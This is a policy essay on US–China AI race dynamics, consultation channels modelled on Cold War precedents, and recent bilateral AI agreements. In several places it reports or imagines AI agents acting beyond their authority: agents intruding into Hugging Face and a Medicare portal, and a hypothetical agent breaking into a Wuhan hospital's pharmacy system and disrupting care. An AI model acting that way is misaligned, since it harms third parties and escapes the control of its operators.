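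*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. For it to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a war without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The American government would also have to care about safety once it had won, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. These objections weaken the plan, but they do not show that a Chinese victory would be tolerable.

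The reply is about a different choice. Katzke and Futerman compare racing to shared restraint, whereas Aschenbrenner compares it to stopping alone. An example shows how both can be right. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, shared restraint 0, losing to the rival −*D*, and a catastrophe −50. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one side races and 20% if both do. If both race and no catastrophe occurs, each is equally likely to win.

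If the rival paces, racing has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50, or −4.1, so the state does better to pace. If the rival races, the expected value of pacing is −0.1 × 50 − 0.9*D* and that of racing is −0.2 × 50 + 0.4 − 0.4*D*, so racing is better whenever *D* is above 9.2. A state that dreads defeat more than this is in an assurance game, and how confident it must be that its rival will pace before it does the same depends on how bad it thinks defeat would be.

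| Cost of losing to the rival, *D* | Confidence needed before the state paces |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 57% |
| 50, as bad as a catastrophe | 83% |

During the Cold War, some Americans said they would rather be dead than Red, which puts *D* at 50 or more. Even at 50, a government in this example should pace if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will too. Aschenbrenner's fear is a reason to demand strong evidence of the rival's restraint, but not to race against a rival that is holding back.

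## What consultation between rivals can and cannot do

A government that must be 83% sure of its rival's restraint before it slows down can get some of that confidence from satellites and spies. Talks may provide more. The United States and the Soviet Union kept several channels of communication open through decades of hostility, with mixed results.

### What a state agrees to when it agrees to talk

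Governments have several ways of dealing with one another about a shared danger, and each commits them to something different.

| | What a state has to do | What it remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell others when a defined event happens | Handle the event as it likes |
| Consultation | Meet, listen and answer questions | Change nothing |
| Negotiation | Bargain over a joint commitment | Reject any text |
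| Regulation | Obey binding rules, or enforce them on its firms | Whatever the rules leave open |

Notification and consultation often go together. Under the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), a state must notify any country that radiation from an accident may affect. It must also respond to that country's requests for consultations, though only "as far as is reasonably practicable".

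Consultation can continue where a government refuses to negotiate. In 1988, American diplomats prepared to join their Soviet counterparts in reviewing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Their instructions, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, were to set out the American position on the main disputes but to "refrain from entering into negotiations".

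### Four uses of a channel

The simplest use of consultation is to pass on facts the other side lacks. After an AI incident, the company has to notice what its system did and tell its government. If the government judges the event serious enough to report, it has to reach the right officials abroad, and they have to warn whoever runs the affected computers. In the Medicare breach, this process failed at the start because OpenAI waited weeks to report what had happened. A line between Washington and Canberra would not have helped unless OpenAI had first told Washington. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would both need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home before they could warn each other.

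Talks can also correct a false belief about the rival. In the earlier example, Beijing's new data centre raised Washington's suspicion from 10% to 18%, which was enough to make Washington race. Suppose Beijing explains that the centre will mostly serve banks and hospitals, and this persuades Washington to raise its estimate of the chance that a harmless government would have built it from 50% to 80%. Washington's suspicion then rises only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 12%, and it keeps pacing.

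Governments also need to agree on which incidents require a warning. Triolo expects that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be one trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. If Washington and Beijing adopted different thresholds, the government with the higher one would think it was keeping the agreement when it didn't report such a breach, and the other would suspect it of hiding something.

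Consultation is most urgent after something has gone wrong. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had sent it. If the two governments had a channel for consultation, Beijing could ask, and Washington could find the agent, stop it and explain what it had done. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident that affects the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

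### Why words alone may not be believed

These uses depend on trust, but Beijing would call its data centre harmless whether or not it was. Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, studies how states can overcome this problem through *costly signals*, actions that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. He set out the theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) and extended it in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

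A government can sacrifice a lot to signal that it is trustworthy without proving that it is. Suppose Washington distrusts Beijing, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1. If Beijing won Washington's trust, Washington would pace. A frightened Beijing would then pace too and get 3, a gain of 2, while an ambitious Beijing would race alone and get 4, a gain of 3. The ambitious government would therefore be willing to give up more to look trustworthy than the frightened one.

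The signal has to require a bigger sacrifice from a state that plans to race than from one that plans to pace. Suppose Beijing gives up computing power worth 0.5 to it if it paces and 3.5 if it races. An ambitious Beijing that gave up the computing power and then raced alone would get 4 − 3.5, or 0.5, which is less than it gets from an open race. It might still give up the computing power and pace, for a payoff of 2.5, but then Washington would have no reason to complain. Kydd shows more generally that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

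The United States could signal that it intends to pace AI development by having its leading AI companies rent a quarter of their chips to hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses, on two-year contracts that the companies cannot cancel. This would hurt a company that means to race more than one that means to pace, which has less use for the chips and would earn rent on them. If each halving of compute shortens a company's lead by a little over three months, giving up a quarter would shorten a lead of six and a half months by about 1.3 months, or a fifth. Beijing would still need some way to check that the companies were not buying replacements.

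A signal reveals less if the sender had little choice, as with Chinese restraint during a shortage of chips.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. But a laboratory game leaves out most of what makes governments suspicious. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment in which Americans took another state's aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of its friendly ones. If officials think the same way, one new round of chip controls could undo several costly gestures.

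### The Moscow–Washington hotline

In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. The two governments agreed on one only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 convinced them that they needed faster communication. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) says they chose a teletype, which sends typed text, because a telephone call might have led to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations.

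The US-Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists) requires each side to keep the hotline working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require either side to send messages or answer them. Operators tested the line every hour, and eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* reports that the Americans often sent baseball scores while the Soviets preferred extracts from Russian literature.

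The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. Moscow armed Egypt and Syria, and Washington had influence over Israel. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and some of them helped. On 6 June, Johnson objected to Soviet press reports that Americans had taken part in the war, and told Kosygin "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials asked their naval crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes fighting Egypt, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson about the enquiry, so American diplomats spent days rebutting a charge Moscow had already dropped.

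On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that American planes were flying to the scene only to investigate, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so.

At other times the hotline did less to calm the crisis. Neither side had used it for more than three weeks before the war, while the danger grew. Kosygin's first message was so vague that Simon and Simon think Moscow probably drafted it in advance, perhaps to gain time for the Arab armies. On 10 June, Kosygin threatened action "including military" unless Israel stopped fighting. The Americans made no counter-threat and assured him that Israel was about to stop, and the war ended that day. Simon and Simon credit this mainly to the level-headed American response.

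The hotline also carried messages faster than the leaders' sources could supply information. Moscow told a KGB officer to find out over lunch how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the lunch came too late to affect the leaders' exchange. An AI hotline could have the same problem on a larger scale. In the five days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the Hugging Face intruders, two presidents could have exchanged dozens of messages without knowing whose agents were responsible.

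### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships and aircraft used to harass each other at sea, and a collision could easily have looked like an act of war. Washington proposed talks in 1968, Moscow accepted in 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Both navies promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships or shine spotlights at their bridges, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. They also agreed to give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises, report incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies, and meet every year to review the agreement, according to FAS.

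The yearly meeting went ahead in 1980 despite serious tension between the two countries. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the meeting, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviet Union might call a postponement a breach and demand a new agreement, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish outings, which offended their hosts, who repeatedly said that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

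In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said the agreement had "worked very well". He said the Soviets stopped a pattern of harassment after the Americans complained about it, and the Americans in turn changed how their planes approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's diplomacy, but his account is more believable because it includes concessions by both sides.

The agreement set no minimum distance between ships, and Soviet vessels bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. It also didn't limit the size of either fleet, and Lehman was building a much larger navy when he praised the agreement. A similar AI agreement could make competition less dangerous without slowing it.

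### The Standing Consultative Commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where American and Soviet officials could discuss complaints about compliance and provide information voluntarily. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the idea dated from the first arms talks of 1969, when both sides expected problems to arise under any agreement.

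The commission did useful work on definitions. In a text published by FAS, it defined the "test ranges" mentioned in the treaty. In an *Agreed Statement Regarding Section III, Paragraph 5 of the Procedures*, the two sides agreed that dismantling a radar "without unreasonable delays" meant finishing within a year of starting. Such definitions prevent arguments later, and an agreement on pacing would need many of them.

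The Krasnoyarsk dispute was a much harder test. In July 1983, the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges and facing outwards, so that neither side could use them in a nationwide missile defence. This one was deep inside the country and faced across Soviet territory. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the SCC, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviets replied that it was for tracking objects in space.

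At least some Soviet officials knew that the radar broke the treaty. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet arms expert Vitaly Katayev admitted that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because of the direction it faced. He also noted that the Americans disputed the story about space.

A review meeting in Geneva in August 1988 ended without agreement. The United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. Moscow stopped construction that October. A year later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He argued that dismantling it would save the treaty and open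 the way to an agreement on strategic arms.

The SCC let Washington press its complaint, but construction continued for five years despite talks there and in other channels. Moscow gave way after Washington had made future treaties depend on the radar and a new leader who wanted those treaties, Mikhail Gorbachev, had taken power. President Reagan's government also made little use of the commission in its first term, when public accusations of cheating made quiet discussion harder, as Everard describes in *Arms Control Discourse*. The commission might have achieved more in a better political climate.

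The Americans discovered the radar themselves. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) explains that each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors, and raised compliance questions in bodies like the SCC. An AI commission would often have weaker evidence to discuss, because satellites can show which way a radar points but not what a data centre is training.

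### Early warning of nuclear accidents

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. A convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes on warnings, followed in September and came into force in October (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). It now has 136 parties (OECD-NEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

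A state must give notice "forthwith" if an accident has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It must report what happened, when and where, and then give details such as the likely cause and the weather. Every party must keep a contact point available at all times. The duty covers accidents at private companies as well as state facilities, and a similar agreement on AI would need to cover private companies too.

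Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the state that had the accident first judges whether it is serious enough to report. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and a country can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no government had reported. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report the release.

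A nuclear accident is hard to hide because neighbours with the right instruments can detect the radiation, but AI agents may leave no such trace. Australia did not notice the agent in its Medicare portal, and a country in that position might never learn that it was owed a warning.

### The channels Beijing closed in 2022

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight countermeasures on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cancelled talks between senior US and Chinese commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings under the two countries' 1998 maritime safety agreement. It also suspended talks on subjects with little connection to Taiwan, such as climate change. China's Defence Ministry called the countermeasures a "necessary warning", according to China Daily.

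UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline too. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but then made little use of it. Beijing had closed these channels when the risk of a clash around Taiwan was unusually high and they might have been most useful.

The maritime meetings of 2022 had much the same purpose as the naval meeting of 1980, and the difference in their fate suggests several things that help a channel survive:

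- **Both sides need the protection.** Soviet and American ships followed each other around the world, so each navy gained from the rules. China mostly meets American warships near its own coast and would prefer them to leave. Making those encounters safer may seem to Beijing like a favour to Washington.
- **Governments need another way to show anger.** The Americans of 1980 gave up dinners and sightseeing but kept the meeting. Beijing used the meetings themselves as the punishment.
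- **Cancelling should have a cost.** Cifrino could warn that postponement might endanger an agreement the US Navy valued. Beijing seems to have expected no comparable loss.
- **The participants should have a practical job to do.** Naval officers came with a list of incidents and could change how their crews behaved.

The two cases suggest that an AI channel would be more likely to last if technical staff met on dates fixed in advance to discuss their own incidents, and if neither government treated the meetings as a reward for good relations. Two cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, and the United States might have cancelled in 1980 if its legal adviser had been less persuasive. Triolo adds that whether an AI channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A company that feared losing its secrets would press its government to send as little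 as possible.

### Talks between experts

Scientists have also talked across hostile borders without representing their governments. The best-known forum is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, helped found them. Participants could try out ideas that no diplomat was ready to propose. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, which limited their independence but also gave them a way to bring ideas home to people in power.

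The best case for the influence of contacts between scientists concerns missile defence. When Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro in June 1967, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that missile defences would push both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's country could be wrong. American scientists had been making McNamara's case to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and other meetings since the early 1960s, and in 1972 Moscow signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that these contacts helped to change Soviet policy. Moscow also had reason to fear that American defences would soon be better than its own, so it might have signed without the contacts.

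The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023, bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xue Lan, who later chaired the panel in Hong Kong, was a signatory.

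There is little evidence that these dialogues have changed policy. Parts of China's safety framework resemble the red lines, as does Gao Wen's willingness in 2026 to restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals. But Chinese advisers read the same research as everyone else and could have reached these views without the dialogues. The dialogues' clearest achievement so far is a list of dangers signed by prominent scientists on both sides. Officials could use it as a first draft of definitions.

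### Talking to gain time

A state can agree to talks without intending to slow down. Kosygin's first hotline message may have been an attempt to stall, and Soviet builders worked on the Krasnoyarsk radar for five years while diplomats argued about it. Five years is far longer than any current estimate of the American lead in AI. A Chinese government that wanted to catch up, or an American government that wanted to stay ahead, could send delegations to every meeting and keep training models.

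Talks alone do not slow either country's AI development. A state that stalls gains only what its rival gives up while waiting, such as a paused training run or a postponed export control. Washington can keep talking but hold back its concessions until Beijing gives up something significant in return, much as it withheld new arms agreements over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Lifland's proposal to stop American research before the talks carries more risk, because a stalling rival would gain on the United States every month, though it would also send a stronger signal.

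Holding back concessions protects a government from being cheated, but it doesn't reduce the danger from AI itself, which may grow while both sides talk and neither slows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is hardest to start late. A deadline would limit both problems. Washington and Beijing could each agree to signal their commitment within six months by making a sacrifice, such as renting out a quarter of their leading companies' chips. If one of them missed the deadline, the other would have lost little by talking and would have more reason for suspicion.

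## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Their leaders may also have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of their published agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI, and they have set themselves no deadline for showing restraint.

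### Two agreements under Biden, then an 18-month gap

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the Geneva meeting as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate. The choice of delegates fits this account. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department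 for North America led China's. Tarun Chhabra, one of the American leaders, later urged the Senate, on Anthropic's behalf, to extend America's lead.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the new dialogue began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Neither government probably had to give up much, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a computer. They also set up no way to verify that the other was complying.

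The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington two months later. Asia Society blames this mainly on how the Americans had staffed the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a person who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

In the spring of 2026, a new American model, Anthropic's Mythos, alarmed officials in both capitals, and they quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI before Trump's state visit to Beijing. After the visit, which ran from 13 to 15 May, China announced a new AI dialogue. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders talked about guardrails but signed nothing. Fudan University was more positive, saying the visit had given AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic talks. Neither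 country promised the other anything new about AI, but the American government had gone from ignoring the subject to raising it, apparently because of evidence of danger.

### One agreement in two versions

Trade negotiators held the next talks in New York in September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

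Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on the 25th, and the Chinese government published its own on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
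| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless while both governments mean the same technology, but it could matter a good deal if they negotiated a limit. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so one side could read a ban on it as covering today's models and the other as covering only models that nobody has built.

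The two versions are otherwise very similar, and they leave out the same things. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An agreement to "exchange views" is the weakest form of consultation.

AI was also a small part of the summit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight items. After the list, it reports that the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

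The leaders' remarks gave little reason to expect more. Before the meeting, Trump said that super intelligence would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called for AI development to remain "always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Xi's phrase is compatible with a slower pace but doesn't commit China to one, because a government can believe it has fast development fully under control.

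### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In a speech in New York nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described what he hoped to get from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted human judgement to remain in command, and said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

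Nothing in the reported speech commits either country to limiting the pace of AI development. Pre-release testing can delay a model that fails, but Bessent spoke of comparing testing methods, not of requiring anyone to test or wait for the results.

The exchange could still help lead to limits, because two governments that measure dangerous abilities in the same way could later agree on what to do when a model reaches a certain score. But comparing tests is also risky. If American officials explain how they test a model's skill at breaking into computers, Chinese officials may learn roughly how skilled American models are. In the theoretical models of close races, such information can make a rival speed up.

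After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead". He said that attacks using AI came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, three days after Washington issued its new chip rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting and a display of friendship.

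The best-known result concerns military AI, and the public evidence for it comes from Bessent. In his CNBC interview on 20 November, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A White House account on X repeated his words. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

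China's account of the meeting is more general. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His statement could cover weapons, but it does not confirm a separate agreement about them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted on 20 November that the White House had not yet published its own account.

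Bessent's two sentences also differ in scope, since one covers every military decision and the other only major actions. Some ships carry an automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own, because a sailor would react too slowly. That gun would break a rule requiring human involvement in every military decision, but probably not a rule about major actions. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

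The details matter most in a fast-moving war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target takes part in the decision but may have little influence over it. The United States also has plans for using machines in war, including an Autonomous Warfare Command that Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced in September.

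If the understanding is genuine, it goes beyond the Lima statement, because it covers all weapons, not only nuclear ones. It restricts how armies use AI, so it would not slow the technology's development. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

Some reports credited the two leaders with something broader. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) comes from BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, and no official text is known to contain the phrase "minimum guardrails". At a press conference the next day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He had moved some way from leaving AI exactly where it was, but he named no rule that he would accept.

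### The November session and the meeting in Miami

The dialogue was due to hold its next session in November, but there is no clear public record that it did. VOA had expected the talks around the time of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said that the summit would advance them. Published accounts say that the two presidents discussed AI, but mention no delegation of AI officials, agenda or joint paper. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two countries achieved even that.

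China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promises an "action plan" for the relationship and more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi plan to meet in mid-December 2026, for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) links the Miami meeting to import duties and to the tariff truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027, but mentions no plans for AI there.

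US and Chinese military officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for their annual talks on safety at sea and in the air, which Beijing had cancelled in 2022. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports that they reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and settled the agenda for a working group in 2027. It is unclear whether they made progress on the memorandum promised in September. The AI dialogue does not yet have a list of past incidents to review or a known date for its next meeting.

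### How an incident channel would work

As Triolo pointed out, companies must report incidents to their own governments before those governments can warn each other. The reporting rules would need a time limit that starts when the company discovers the incident, since OpenAI took 29 days to write to Australia after its security team recorded the Medicare breach.

The governments then need a threshold for passing on a report. Suppose that American agents enter Chinese computers without permission 400 times a year and cause serious harm in four of those cases. If every unauthorised entry required a warning, as Triolo's example suggests, Beijing would receive more than one a day and might soon stop reading them carefully. If only serious harm required one, which is closer to what Kyle Chan of Brookings expects, Beijing would receive four a year, but the sender often can't see the harm. For example,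 an American company can tell from its records that its agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, but not that the hospital's pharmacy has stopped working.

A better threshold would depend on the kind of system the agent entered, because the sender can see that. The two governments could require an immediate warning when an agent enters a hospital, power grid, bank or military network, whether or not anyone has noticed damage, and put the other cases in a monthly list. The country that suffers the harm would also need the right to ask questions without waiting for a warning.

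Triolo expects that each government would also need dedicated technical staff to answer alerts, perhaps at an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Economic officials have led the talks so far, but neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry is well placed to trace a runaway agent at any hour. Trade officials meet often, which has kept AI on the agenda, but a dispute over tariffs could end the AI talks if they remain part of the trade consultations.

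Secrecy is the hardest part to arrange. A useful warning contains the time, the computers affected, what the agent did and how to stop it. It does not need to include the model's weights, training methods or test results. But even a short warning reveals that a company has agents capable of the break-in, and if it includes how the agent got in, the receiving government could use the same weakness against others. The receiving government also discloses sensitive information when it admits which of its hospitals has failed. The governments could promise to use such information only for repairs, but neither could check that the other kept the promise.

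They would also have to decide which country is responsible for an agent. A criminal in a third country can run an open Chinese model without any Chinese person knowing. Beijing could not warn of an attack it could not see, nor could it switch the agent off. If the duty to warn covered every incident involving a country's models, China would constantly break it. It makes more sense to give the duty to the country where the operator or the computers are, because its government can order someone to shut the agent down. Bessent's complaint about attacks with Chinese models suggests that Washington may not readily accept this arrangement.

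### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company runs an agent that compares medicine prices around the world. The agent breaks into the pharmacy system of a Wuhan hospital without being told to, and its flood of requests crashes the system. Doctors can no longer see which drugs their patients are taking, so the hospital postpones operations and turns ambulances away. With a working channel, the next hours might go as follows.

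- **Hour 2.** The hospital's technicians trace the requests to a data centre in Oregon and tell the Chinese authorities. They don't know which customer is responsible, because spies, criminals and ordinary companies can all rent computers there.
- **Hour 4.** The Chinese contact sends Washington the exact times and network addresses, describes the hospital's condition, and asks for help in stopping the traffic. The message accuses nobody.
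- **Hour 5.** The American duty officer confirms that the message has arrived and asks the data centre who was using those computers.
- **Hour 9.** The data centre names the company. Its engineers find the agent, save its records and stop it.
- **Hour 10.** Washington replies that the agent belonged to a private company, that nobody ordered the break-in, and that the agent is no longer running. It lists the accounts the agent used and the settings it changed.
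- **Hour 14.** The hospital closes the accounts and restores its system. Beijing confirms this, and Washington sends a full report later in the week.

Beijing would have good reason to doubt the reply, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. It believes that an innocent government would certainly claim an accident and that a guilty one would do so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the claim alone lowers Beijing's estimate only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7), or 28%.

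The list of accounts and settings reduces suspicion much more. Beijing might think that an innocent government would supply a correct list 90% of the time, but a guilty one only 20% of the time, because it would be undoing its own attack. Once the list proves correct, Beijing's suspicion falls from 30% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63), or about 9%. The channel should carry technical details as well as diplomatic messages, because a guilty government would be reluctant to help repair the damage.

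The timetable is optimistic. At hour 5 the duty officer can ask the data centre for a name, but the data centre can refuse unless American law obliges it to answer. Five days passed between Hugging Face's public notice and OpenAI's admission, even though both companies are in the same country. If Washington has found nothing by hour 10, it should say that it is still looking, because a denial that later proved false would damage the channel for years.

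The case goes better if the company notices the problem first. It could stop the agent and warn Washington before the hospital had traced anything, and Washington would tell Beijing about the cause and the remedy together. Beijing would also have stronger evidence of good faith, because Washington would have volunteered the information before anyone asked.

### Results so far

Measured against the four uses of consultation, the agreements provide the beginnings of an arrangement for emergencies and much less for anything else.

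| Use of consultation | What the two countries have agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on facts | To set up an incident channel | Reporting rules for companies, staff, a time limit |
| Correcting false beliefs about the rival | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Any known exchange about each side's plans or pace |
| Agreeing on definitions | Nothing public | The meaning of "incident" and of "major military actions" |
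| Responding after something goes wrong | To set up an incident channel and conclude a military memorandum | A duty to answer, named contacts, practice |

The gap in the second row matters most for pacing, because a warning about a stray agent gives a government almost no information about how fast its rival is training new models. A channel that worked well in several incidents could still make each side's promises more believable.

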